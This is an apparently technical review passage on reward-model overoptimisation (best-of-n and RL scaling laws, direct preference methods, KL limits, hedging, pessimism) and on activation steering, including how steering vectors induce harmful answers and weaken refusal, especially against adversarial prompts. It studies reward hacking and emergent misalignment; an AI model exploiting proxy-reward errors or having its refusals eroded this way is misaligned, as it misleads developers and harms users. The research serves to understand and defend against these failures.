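$$\frac{\mathrm{Var(gold)}}{\mathrm{Var(gold)} + \mathrm{Var(noise)}}$$

points of gold. With equal variances that is half a point, which is disappointing but never negative. Noise of this kind can explain why α is lower than the proxy's scores would suggest, but not the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and most of β, to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops being true. This fits the fall in β for larger proxies, though the experiment did not examine which features the proxies had got wrong.

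### Predicting the curve beyond the data

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and found that a curve fitted only to the earlier range accurately predicted the new gold scores. This was a true advance prediction, because the new data had no influence on the form of the law or its constants. A researcher who tries many formulas on a complete curve will usually find one that fits, but that fit is much weaker evidence about how the next setting will behave.

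The forecast extended to sixty times as many samples, but this increased d, the variable that the law uses, by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The result supports a modest extrapolation in d, and gives little reason to trust the same curve at d = 6.

The test was weaker for reinforcement learning because Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying several on their data, although they fitted its constants at low KL divergence and checked them at higher values. One formula they rejected, which used log(1 + d) instead of log d, behaved more sensibly near the starting model but extrapolated much worse. The formula they chose can't be right at d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

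They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, even though it was the quantity they were optimising. Formulas fitted at low KL divergence consistently underestimated the proxy score at higher KL divergence. A developer who sees either the proxy score or the gold score behaving as expected therefore can't infer that the other is too.

The forecast could be tested because the gold model can rate 60,000 responses to a question as easily as ten, so gold scores were available at every value of n. A developer using human raters could in principle buy ratings at a few small values of n, fit α and β, and predict the peak. Checking that prediction would require more ratings beyond the peak, and human ratings are noisier than the gold model's.

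However, the gold score also comes from a model. The experiment measures how a proxy departs from its 6-billion-parameter teacher, but doesn't measure whether that teacher reflects what people want. If the gold model also overrates long answers, its score may keep rising after human readers find the answers too long. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that errors shared between reward models might make the synthetic results transfer poorly.

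The same KL divergence can mean different things for different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it overoptimised more slowly per nat. A model can increase the divergence by changing its wording in ways that affect neither reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. The two methods looked more alike when gold scores were plotted against proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak. A limit of 10 nats chosen from best-of-n data should therefore not be applied to reinforcement learning.

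In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the KL penalty. A heavier penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would have. It also allowed a higher proxy score at a given distance, but with no measurable gain in the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

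They also expected the laws might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models of 2022 could not do.

### Training on preferences directly

Some methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the implicit reward of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. There is some reason to hope that this removes the problem, because no separate reward model can give a strange response a high score.

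In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that over-optimisation also happens with methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. They used three such methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL penalty, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, models often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the training data, then got worse. The 1-billion-weight model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

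When win rates replaced gold scores, the reinforcement learning law had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law, so these data can't distinguish the two laws. The laws were also fitted to curves already measured, so the good fit isn't the same kind of evidence as the 60,000-sample experiment.

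This happens because the data only partly constrain the model's probabilities. Suppose a dataset contains two responses to which the starting model assigns equal probability, and two people disagreed about which was better. The training loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, and is lowest when they are equal. A model can reach that minimum by giving each response 50%, or by giving both almost no probability and putting nearly all of it on a third response that nobody rated. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference in an artificial task, and all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

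A developer who watched only the training statistics would probably miss the point where the win rate starts to fall. Among models of the same size, how accurately the implicit reward picked the preferred response had no discernible relation to the win rate. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### When a KL limit protects

Developers often cap the KL divergence from the starting model, or adjust the penalty to hold it near a target, in the hope that a model close to the starting one can't do much harm. Whether this works depends partly on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward model's score as true quality plus an error. They distinguish light-tailed distributions, such as the normal, where extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast,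 from heavy-tailed ones, where they become rare more slowly than any exponential.

If the starting model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then some model achieves any average score one cares to name while staying within any KL limit above zero. The proof gives a recipe: choose a very high threshold t, and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t. This lifts the average by about c or more, and the divergence is roughly

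$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log \frac{c/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}.$$

The logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows. In an invented example with c = 10, scores exceed t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding it after the change | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
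| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward model's scores have a heavy tail, a model that behaves normally in all but one response in 100,000 can have a far higher average score than the starting model, with almost no KL divergence from it. If true quality is light-tailed, the gain in true quality shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The model then has an excellent score but is no better than the starting model, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

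If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for keeping only responses above a very high score, under slightly stronger assumptions, so the importance of tails isn't specific to KL divergence.

The theorems mean that a small KL divergence guarantees nothing about a score with heavy-tailed errors. A KL limit therefore doesn't exclude the bad models, though the theorems don't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think true quality would probably end up near the starting model's under such a limit, but they base this on a toy model rather than a proof. Bounding the reward would prevent the catastrophe but can introduce other errors. For example, an agent that trades shares would have no reason to avoid losses beyond the bound.

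The paper also examined the tails of two open reward models. The scores of ordinary text from Llama 2-7B-Chat were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. These results suggest that the tails are light, although no search can cover every sequence.

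If the tails are light, errors that are independent of quality shouldn't produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, so the errors probably depend on quality. Suppose, following an example in the paper, that quality varies normally with a standard deviation of 1, and that the proxy is exact except for middling responses, those with quality between −1 and 1, where it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then go mostly to middling responses with large positive errors. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.7, but those that score above 3 average only about 0.3, so stricter selection can lower quality. Quality can even fall below the starting model's average if the responses with the largest errors tend to be poor, as repetitive three-page replies would be. A KL limit can help in such cases, but the right value has to be found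 by experiment.

The right value may not carry over from one model to the next. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights reached their gold peaks at almost the same divergence. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained the three Pythia sizes by reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. The 2.8-billion-weight model, however, severely overoptimized at levels of KL divergence at which the models with 1 and 6.9 billion weights did not. It never beat its starting point at any of six bonus strengths, while ordinary training with a KL penalty worked at a learning rate at least ten times higher.

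Part of the reason is that the entropy bonus does not pull the model back towards the starting model. A KL penalty grows as the model drifts away, whereas an entropy bonus grows as the model gives its own responses less probability, which can reward further drift. This helps explain why the method is unstable, but not why the middle-sized model suffered most. Each configuration was run only once, so chance may account for some of the odd ordering. Even so, finding that a limit is safe for a smaller and a larger model in the same family is weak evidence that it will be safe for the model in between.

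### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one that links the number of comparisons M to the KL budget K. In their mathematical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of responses suit any given prompt. The average gain over the starting model is then at most

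$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two limits. First, a model that moves K nats can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is the square-root growth seen early in Gao's curves. Second, the data contain M comparisons, which involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, so the best possible choice is the best of roughly 2pM suitable responses. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the bound.

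This suggests letting K grow by the same amount as log(pM). Since p is unknown, the rule can't set a budget, but it can be used to adjust one. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, where the divergence is close to log n − 1, that means ten times as many samples.

To test the law, they used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, tried best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in M. The gains from more data are evidently small, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

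The exact form is less certain. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% for the same proxy, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the $\log M$ line fit slightly better when the preference labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ was more clearly the better fit. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts also grew with the dataset, from 2 to 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

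The law describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it. In the theory, a gain limited by data levels off, so how much is lost by exceeding the budget still has to be measured. The experiments tested peak scores, not the recommended budget, and they selected or reweighted existing responses without training a model on the proxy.

### Collecting labels, hedging and pessimism

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons from the optimised model and refit the reward model, which moves the fitted range along with the model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning law implies for this. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gold score is

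$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

With the invented constants above, four rounds would add about 1.5 to a peak score of 1.08. They didn't run this experiment, and they expect the formula to fail for very short rounds, where the law is wrong.

A cheaper approach is to keep the flawed proxy and stop at the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this hedging. They rank the starting model's responses by proxy score and write u for a response's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n picks a response at position u with density $nu^{n-1}$, so knowing the average true quality r(u) at each position is enough to calculate the result for every n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the n at which the slope is zero:

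$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

As an invented example, suppose proxy scores u are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and a response with score u has true quality r(u) = u − u²⁰/2. Quality rises with the proxy score for most responses, but a response with the maximum score has a quality of only 0.5. If we sample n responses independently and choose the one with the highest proxy score, its average quality is n/(n+1) − n/(2(n+20)), which rises from 0.48 at n = 1 to 0.75 at n = 8 and then falls towards 0.5.

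This curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. Suppose responses are worth 1 if their proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.07 at n = 30 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold when quality rises and then falls only once as proxy rank increases. This may be common, but it is an assumption about the proxy, and a developer who finds a peak can't rule out a different pattern among higher-ranked responses without checking them.

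A controlled test used 60,000 responses to one prompt and a proxy that was exactly right except in its top 5%, where a higher score meant lower quality. From about n = 50, a tuned version of best-of-n that chooses partly at random among the samples gained about 10% in true reward over plain best-of-n. A second test used small proxies trained on the choices of a larger reward model, with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each. Tuning recovered the peak in true reward wherever there was one. If a proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was to use the starting model without selection.

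Hedging requires true scores for a one-time calibration, so it extends the fitted range with new measurements instead of extrapolating. At n = 1,000, the chosen response almost always comes from the proxy's top 1%, but 500 responses chosen at random for calibration would include only about five of those. Labelling extra responses with high proxy scores would be a better use of the same money.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid the need for true scores by penalising unfamiliar responses. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical responses from the language model. The network's error is larger on responses unlike these, so it measures how atypical a response is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward and choose the response with the highest result, an approach known as pessimism.

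They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). The small network learned only from responses to GSM8K training questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples and at 512, the highest number tried.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
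|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, and the combined score beat the reward model everywhere. On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward did even better. The reward model seems to have made selection worse there, so those results are stronger evidence for avoiding strange responses than for combining the two signals. A stronger penalty also helped in a separate comparison on GSM8K, where accuracy at 512 samples was 72.5% when the penalty had a fifth of the total weight and 81.0% when it had four fifths.

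Yu and colleagues prove that pessimism beats plain best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear rewards, under fairly strong conditions. In practice, the method penalises even excellent answers if they are unusual. Their tests stop at 512 samples, a distance of 5.2 nats, which is less than the range on which Gao and colleagues first fitted their law. Because the language model was never trained against the penalty, the results also don't show whether reinforcement learning would find bad responses that the small network wrongly scores as typical.

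## Steering vectors beyond their usual strength

Steering can give later layers of the model activations that no ordinary text would produce. As the steering strength α grows, the target trait usually becomes more common at first. Then a few words dominate the output, and in the limit the output no longer depends on the prompt. Some side effects, including weaker refusal of harmful requests, can appear while the text still looks normal.

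### Building and adding the vector

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, built their steering vectors from texts that language models wrote. They had Gemma 3 12B, an open chat model, write 500 texts that showed a trait such as joy. For comparison they used 500 texts that either showed the opposite trait or were written by the model to be steered from an empty prompt. They ran every text through the model to be steered and averaged the activations at one layer over the tokens of each text, then over the texts in each set. The vector $v$ was the difference between the two averages. They added $\alpha v$ at the same layer to every token of the prompt.

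In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its result to the activations it receives instead of replacing them, so $\alpha v$ is still part of the sum after the last layer.

### How word probabilities respond

To work out what α does, Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a much simpler model. It stores one vector for each prompt and turns that vector into token scores with a single matrix. They assumed that this model had learned the token frequencies in its training data exactly, that every token belongs to one concept, and that a token is more common after prompts about its own concept. Steering then changes the probability of a token $z$ as follows:

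$$p_\alpha(z) \;\propto\; p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}.$$

$M(z)$ is the average log-probability of $z$ after texts that show the trait, minus its average log-probability after the comparison texts. This formula matches the λ formula for rewards, except that $M(z)$ replaces the log ratio. A token's probability therefore also rises with α only while its $M$ is above the current average.

In an invented example, a company steers its customer-service model towards apologising, and the reply must begin with one of four words. Each unit of steering strength α multiplies the four words' weights by 0.36, 1, 5 and 10 respectively, before rescaling.

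| First word | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 70% | 25% | 2.5% | 0.01% |
| We | 20% | 20% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Sorry | 9% | 45% | 63.6% | 36.0% |
| Apologies | 1% | 10% | 28.3% | 63.9% |
| Both apologetic words | 10% | 55% | 91.8% | 99.9% |

The probability of "Sorry" peaks just below α = 2 and then falls as "Apologies" becomes more likely, although both are what the company wanted. "We" also has a small peak, of about 23.5%, near α = 0.5. Under the theorem, every token's probability has one such peak, except that tokens with the highest $M$ always become more likely as α increases and those with the lowest always become less likely. Tokens of the target concept peak at higher strengths than all others, which leaves a useful range where the target is common and the model still has several ways to express it.

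In the simplified model, the total probability of the target concept's tokens always rises with α, because the average $M$ of those tokens is always higher than the average $M$ of the others. The difference between the two averages is the slope of the total's log-odds. If it were constant, the total would follow an exact sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off near 100%. In the example, the log-odds rise by 2.4 over the first unit of α and by 2.2 over the second, so the curve is close to a sigmoid.

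If a concept contains neither the highest-$M$ nor the lowest-$M$ token, its probability goes to zero as α grows large in either direction. According to the paper's prose, such a concept returns to its unsteered level, but the formula and its proof give zero.

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the true next token, rises near α = 0 by approximately

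$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2} \times (\text{average variance of } M \text{ within a prompt}).$$

The rise in loss has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its training data, and the slope at a minimum is zero. Doubling a small α therefore roughly quadruples the rise. The approximation quickly becomes inaccurate as α grows. For the four words above, it predicts a rise of 0.36 nats at α = 1, but the exact rise is 0.55. A developer who finds a negligible rise at tiny strengths has therefore learned little about the rise at α = 1, and even less about the rise at α = 4.

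### Why the prompt stops mattering

At very large α, the simplified model would put all its probability on the highest-$M$ tokens, and its cross-entropy would grow without limit. Real language models level off because they normalise their activations. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a token's activation vector $h$ by its length:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

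where $d$ is the number of entries and γ contains one learned scale for each entry. The result depends on the direction of $h$ but not on its length.

If two prompts have activations (0, 4) and (3, −4), adding the steering vector (1, 0) at strength α = 100 changes them to (100, 4) and (103, −4). Scaling these to length 1 gives about (0.999, 0.040) and (0.999, −0.039), which removes almost all the difference between the prompts.

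The later layers can't restore it. Each normalises its input, so the amount it adds stays bounded as $\alpha v$ grows. Before the final normalisation, the activation is the original one plus $\alpha v$ plus a bounded remainder, so its direction approaches that of $v$. The token scores therefore approach $\mathrm{LN}(v)W^\top$, where $W$ is the matrix that converts activations into scores. This limit doesn't depend on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this result for transformers with normalisation, but the peaks, the sigmoid and the quadratic rise have been proved only for the simplified model.

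### What eleven models did

The researchers then steered eleven real models, from a one-layer network to models with 8 billion weights, towards 12 traits and topics. At middle and late layers, most of the words that were most probable at high strength rose and fell in probability as predicted, while a few kept rising. At α = 200, the most probable next words for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Steering at early layers more often promoted words unrelated to the trait. The theory was less successful at identifying which words would become most probable at high strength. These words generally had extreme values of $M$ when the researchers steered the last layer, but not an intermediate one.

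At each steering strength, Gemma 3 12B judged whether each of 32 completions for each of 12 prompts expressed the concept. Most curves of concept expression against strength were roughly sigmoidal, but some dipped where the steered model produced mainly punctuation. The curve for "evil" in the smallest Gemma model had an early bump because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as expressing the concept. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed most of the bump.

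Under the original instructions, any related word counted, even in a text that made no sense, so gibberish could score 100%. These curves measure how often the trait's vocabulary appears, but a developer would want to know much more about a polite or honest model.

The predictions for cross-entropy matched the results best. In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U-shaped curve around a steering strength of α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell as steering towards evil became stronger.

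### Leaving the familiar region

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers changes to weights as well as activations. A steering vector moves the activation by $mv$, where the multiplier $m$ plays the role of α. A weight change $\Delta W$ moves it by $m\,\Delta W h$, where $h$ is the activation that enters the changed layer. The two look alike at a single layer, but the effect of a weight change depends on the prompt through $h$, so the proof that the prompt stops mattering doesn't carry over directly to weight changes.

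One method for separating the trait from general competence uses pairs of answers to the same question, one with the trait and one with its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's, and utility is the log-odds of their sum. Suppose a model gives a polite answer a probability of 3% and a rude one 1%, and steering changes these to 2% and 0.1%. Preference rises from 1.1 to 3.0, while utility falls from −3.2 to −3.8. Utility might have fallen because the model has become incoherent, or because it now gives more probability to a third answer that is just as good.

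They tested Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B with steering vectors, with edits to one weight matrix, and with LoRA, which restricts a weight change to a few directions. The response curves looked much the same for all three methods. Preference rose almost linearly at small $m$, then levelled off. Utility was highest near $m = 0$ and declined on both sides, though in some cases it rose slightly at a small non-zero $m$. This rise doesn't contradict the cross-entropy theorem, which concerns a perfectly trained model and its own training data.

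Xu and colleagues explain the curves by assuming that ordinary activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that later layers work less reliably as steering moves activations away from it. They call this loss validity decay, and model it and its effect on preference as

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}, \qquad \text{preference} = (am + c)\,D(m) + b.$$

The activation is closest to the surface at $m_0$, $L$ sets how far it can move before reliability starts to fall, and $p$ sets how quickly reliability falls. Positive and negative $m$ have separate values of all three. Preference is linear in $m$ while $D$ is close to 1. Further out, as $D$ decays, the gain eventually disappears if $p$ is above ½, levels off if $p$ is exactly ½, and keeps growing if $p$ is below ½.

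A formula this flexible can match most plausible response curves. It explained more than 95% of the variation in most of the sweeps, but the researchers fitted it to those same sweeps, so this is weaker evidence than Gao and colleagues' advance prediction for best-of-n. Xu and colleagues also assumed that the surface exists and did not measure distances from it. Validity decay is a reasonable account of why steering fails, but developers can't yet use it to predict where the failure will start, or whether a vector tuned in chat will work in an agent.

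### From harmful answers to gibberish

A test on a larger model shows how quickly behaviour can change. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, built on the finding that a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples may behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. They then added these vectors to the original model at its first 16 layers and gave it 313 harmful requests. A judge model scored whether each answer was coherent and whether it was harmful.

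At a steering strength of α = 1, all 313 answers were coherent, and only one was harmful. The number of coherent harmful answers rose to 27 at α = 2 and 117 at α = 2.5, then fell to 40 at α = 3 and zero at α = 5. Most of that fall occurred because fewer answers were coherent. Only 63 were coherent at α = 3 and 4 at α = 5, and one output at α = 5 was little more than formatting marks.

At α = 3, 40 of the model's 63 coherent answers (63%) were harmful, compared with 0.3% at α = 1. At α = 5, none of the four coherent answers was harmful, but with so few, a true rate as high as 53% can't be excluded at 95% confidence. Counting gibberish as harmless would therefore give α = 5 a lower harm score than α = 1.

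Strength 1 has a more specific meaning for this vector than usual, because it adds exactly the average change in activations that fine-tuning caused. Yet the steered model gave coherent harmful answers to only 0.3% of the requests at that strength, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model. Matching the average activations evidently did not reproduce the fine-tuned model's behaviour, even with vectors added at 16 layers.

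A strength is also hard to interpret without knowing which layers the vectors were added to. In a separate comparison at α = 3, adding vectors at layers 22 to 25 produced 105 coherent harmful answers, while adding them only at layers 24 and 25 produced one. The comparison changed both the position and the number of layers, so it can't show which mattered more.

As a control, Cao and colleagues built a vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code and applied it at layers 22 to 25 with α = 3. All 313 answers were coherent and none was harmful, compared with 23.3% for the insecure-code vector in the matching test. The direction of the vector probably explains much of this difference. But the researchers didn't give the two vectors the same length, so the secure-code vector may also have changed the model's activations less.

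### Pathways that ordinary inputs never use

A steered model can give the intended answer for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, constructed a small network that makes this easy to see. It receives four numbers and passes them to three units, each of which outputs zero unless its sum is positive:

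$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. Its ordinary A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates the first unit, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates the second. Its ordinary B activations, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no units. The third unit is inactive on all four.

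The difference between the average A and the average B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers "A". But the first two units are still inactive, and the answer comes entirely from the third unit, which no ordinary input activates. Adding the same vector to the second B activation also gives "A", but through the first unit, as an ordinary A input might. Because the answer is the same in both cases, we can't tell them apart from the answer alone.

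All this happens at α = 1. For the first B activation, the silent unit becomes active at α = 0.67, before either of the ordinary units. At α = 2, it supplies 2.0 of the units' total output of 2.5. Raising the strength makes the answer look more secure, but most of the output still comes from the abnormal pathway.

A newly active pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, which Grant and colleagues call dormant behavioural changes. They added a third answer, C, that depends on a separate context signal. An ordinary B activation produces C only when that signal exceeds 1.25, but after steering, a signal of 0.75 is enough. Steering would therefore look successful in every test with a signal below 0.75 and fail when the signal reached 0.8.

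The harmful cases are small networks built as demonstrations. In real models, the researchers measured how far three common kinds of intervention, including adding a difference of means, moved activations from their natural distribution. All three shifts were larger than the distance between natural samples. These measurements make abnormal pathways plausible in large models, but they don't show how often such pathways affect behaviour. Testing for them is hard because nobody can try every context, and a probe that reads the trait from the steered activations may only detect the added vector.

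### Effects on refusal

Safety tests on steered language models give more direct evidence of side effects. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered chat models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. To preserve refusals of harmful requests, they included examples of such refusals when building the vectors. The table shows results for a difference-of-means vector in the 8-billion-weight Llama model. The safety score is one minus a harmfulness score from a separate classifier.

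| Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Safety on plain harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Safety on harmful requests with adversarial text added | 0.55 | 0.27 |

A developer who checked only the first three rows might accept the small losses and miss the large one. The pattern held across all 20 combinations of model and method. On plain harmful requests, safety improved in nine combinations and fell by at most 0.10 in the others. With adversarial text added, safety fell in all 20, by 0.05 to 0.30.

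Some damage to refusal is unsurprising here, because answering requests that only sound dangerous is closely related to answering dangerous ones. But vectors unrelated to dangerous requests can also weaken refusal. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work in which vectors that made models follow an output format such as JSON also made adversarial prompts more successful. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Steering with harmless features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts, had comparable effects.

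One explanation is that a steering vector contains a part that interferes with refusal. If $v = v_{\text{trait}} + v_{\text{safety}}$, where $v_{\text{safety}}$ is that part, then steering at strength α also adds $\alpha v_{\text{safety}}$, and interference too small to notice at α = 1 is three times as large at α = 3. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) supports this view. Its method searches for the interfering part and removes it while limiting false refusals. The intended effect is largely preserved because the interfering part contributes little to it.

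The remedy has limits, however. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* notes that nobody knows how many directions matter for safety, and that deleting the known refusal directions doesn't fully restore safety. The random-direction result is another reason for caution. In a model with 4,096 activation entries, on average only about 0.24% of a random vector's squared length lies within any given set of 10 directions. So either refusal is sensitive to very small pushes along those directions, or a large push in almost any direction can disturb it. If the second is true, removing one part of the vector won't make high strengths safe.

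### Keeping activations in range

The simplest limit is on the steering strength, α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the highest strength before the output clearly degenerates, then choosing the strength below it that gives the most of the trait without exceeding a quality budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy. This is sensible, but a budget that measures only quality can miss harmful answers. The 117 harmful answers at α = 2.5 in Cao and colleagues' sweep were all coherent, so a coherence check would not have flagged any of them. The budget also needs to include refusal, measured with and without adversarial text.

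Another proposal is to follow the curved surface of ordinary activations instead of moving in a straight line. Suppose these activations lie on a circle of radius 1. A straight step of length α along the tangent ends a distance of $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2} - 1$ outside the circle, which is 0.005 at α = 0.1, 0.41 at α = 1 and 2.2 at α = 3. This would explain why small steps often seem harmless, and a path that followed the circle would avoid the error.

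The evidence for staying near ordinary activations is encouraging but indirect. Grant and colleagues trained interventions to land close to the average of real activations that had the desired property. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this objective a modest weight brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a small network with ten artificial classes, the objective cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and interventions with smaller distances transferred better to classes they had not been trained on. The evidence is indirect because these interventions replaced one value with another that the model already used, whereas people usually raise α to make a trait stronger than it ever is in ordinary text.

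This limit may be unavoidable when steering follows the surface of ordinary activations. If ordinary text produces activations only up to a certain level of apology, a path that stays among those activations has to stop at that level. Continuing the curve past the data would again be extrapolation, and would also require guessing the curve's shape.

Keeping steered activations between real ones isn't sufficient either. Grant and colleagues moved the steered B activations in their small network to the nearest mixture of A activations, and the answer changed back to B. They took this as confirmation that steering had originally worked by leaving the natural range. But the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and the network has no active unit there. The average of two typical A activations is therefore not itself an A, so the network's failure to answer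 "A" there is weak evidence about how the vector worked.

Capping leaves the vector unchanged but limits how far an activation may go along it, for example to the highest value seen on ordinary inputs. This works well in the small network. The cap stops the first B activation at α = 0.67, just before the silent unit would become active, so the answer stays B. It stops the second at α = 1.33, where the two ordinary units produce the answer A. The cap succeeds because the silent unit happens to respond to the capped direction. If the network also had a unit computing $h_1 + h_2 - 1$, that unit would be silent on all four ordinary inputs but active for the second B activation even with the cap.

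Capping each entry separately has a similar weakness. The combination (1, 1, 1, 0) keeps every entry within its usual range but still activates the original silent unit. A cap does rule out the extreme strengths at which the prompt stops mattering, without requiring knowledge of the surface. Goyal and Daumé did not test a cap, so it is unknown whether one would have prevented the loss of refusal they measured.

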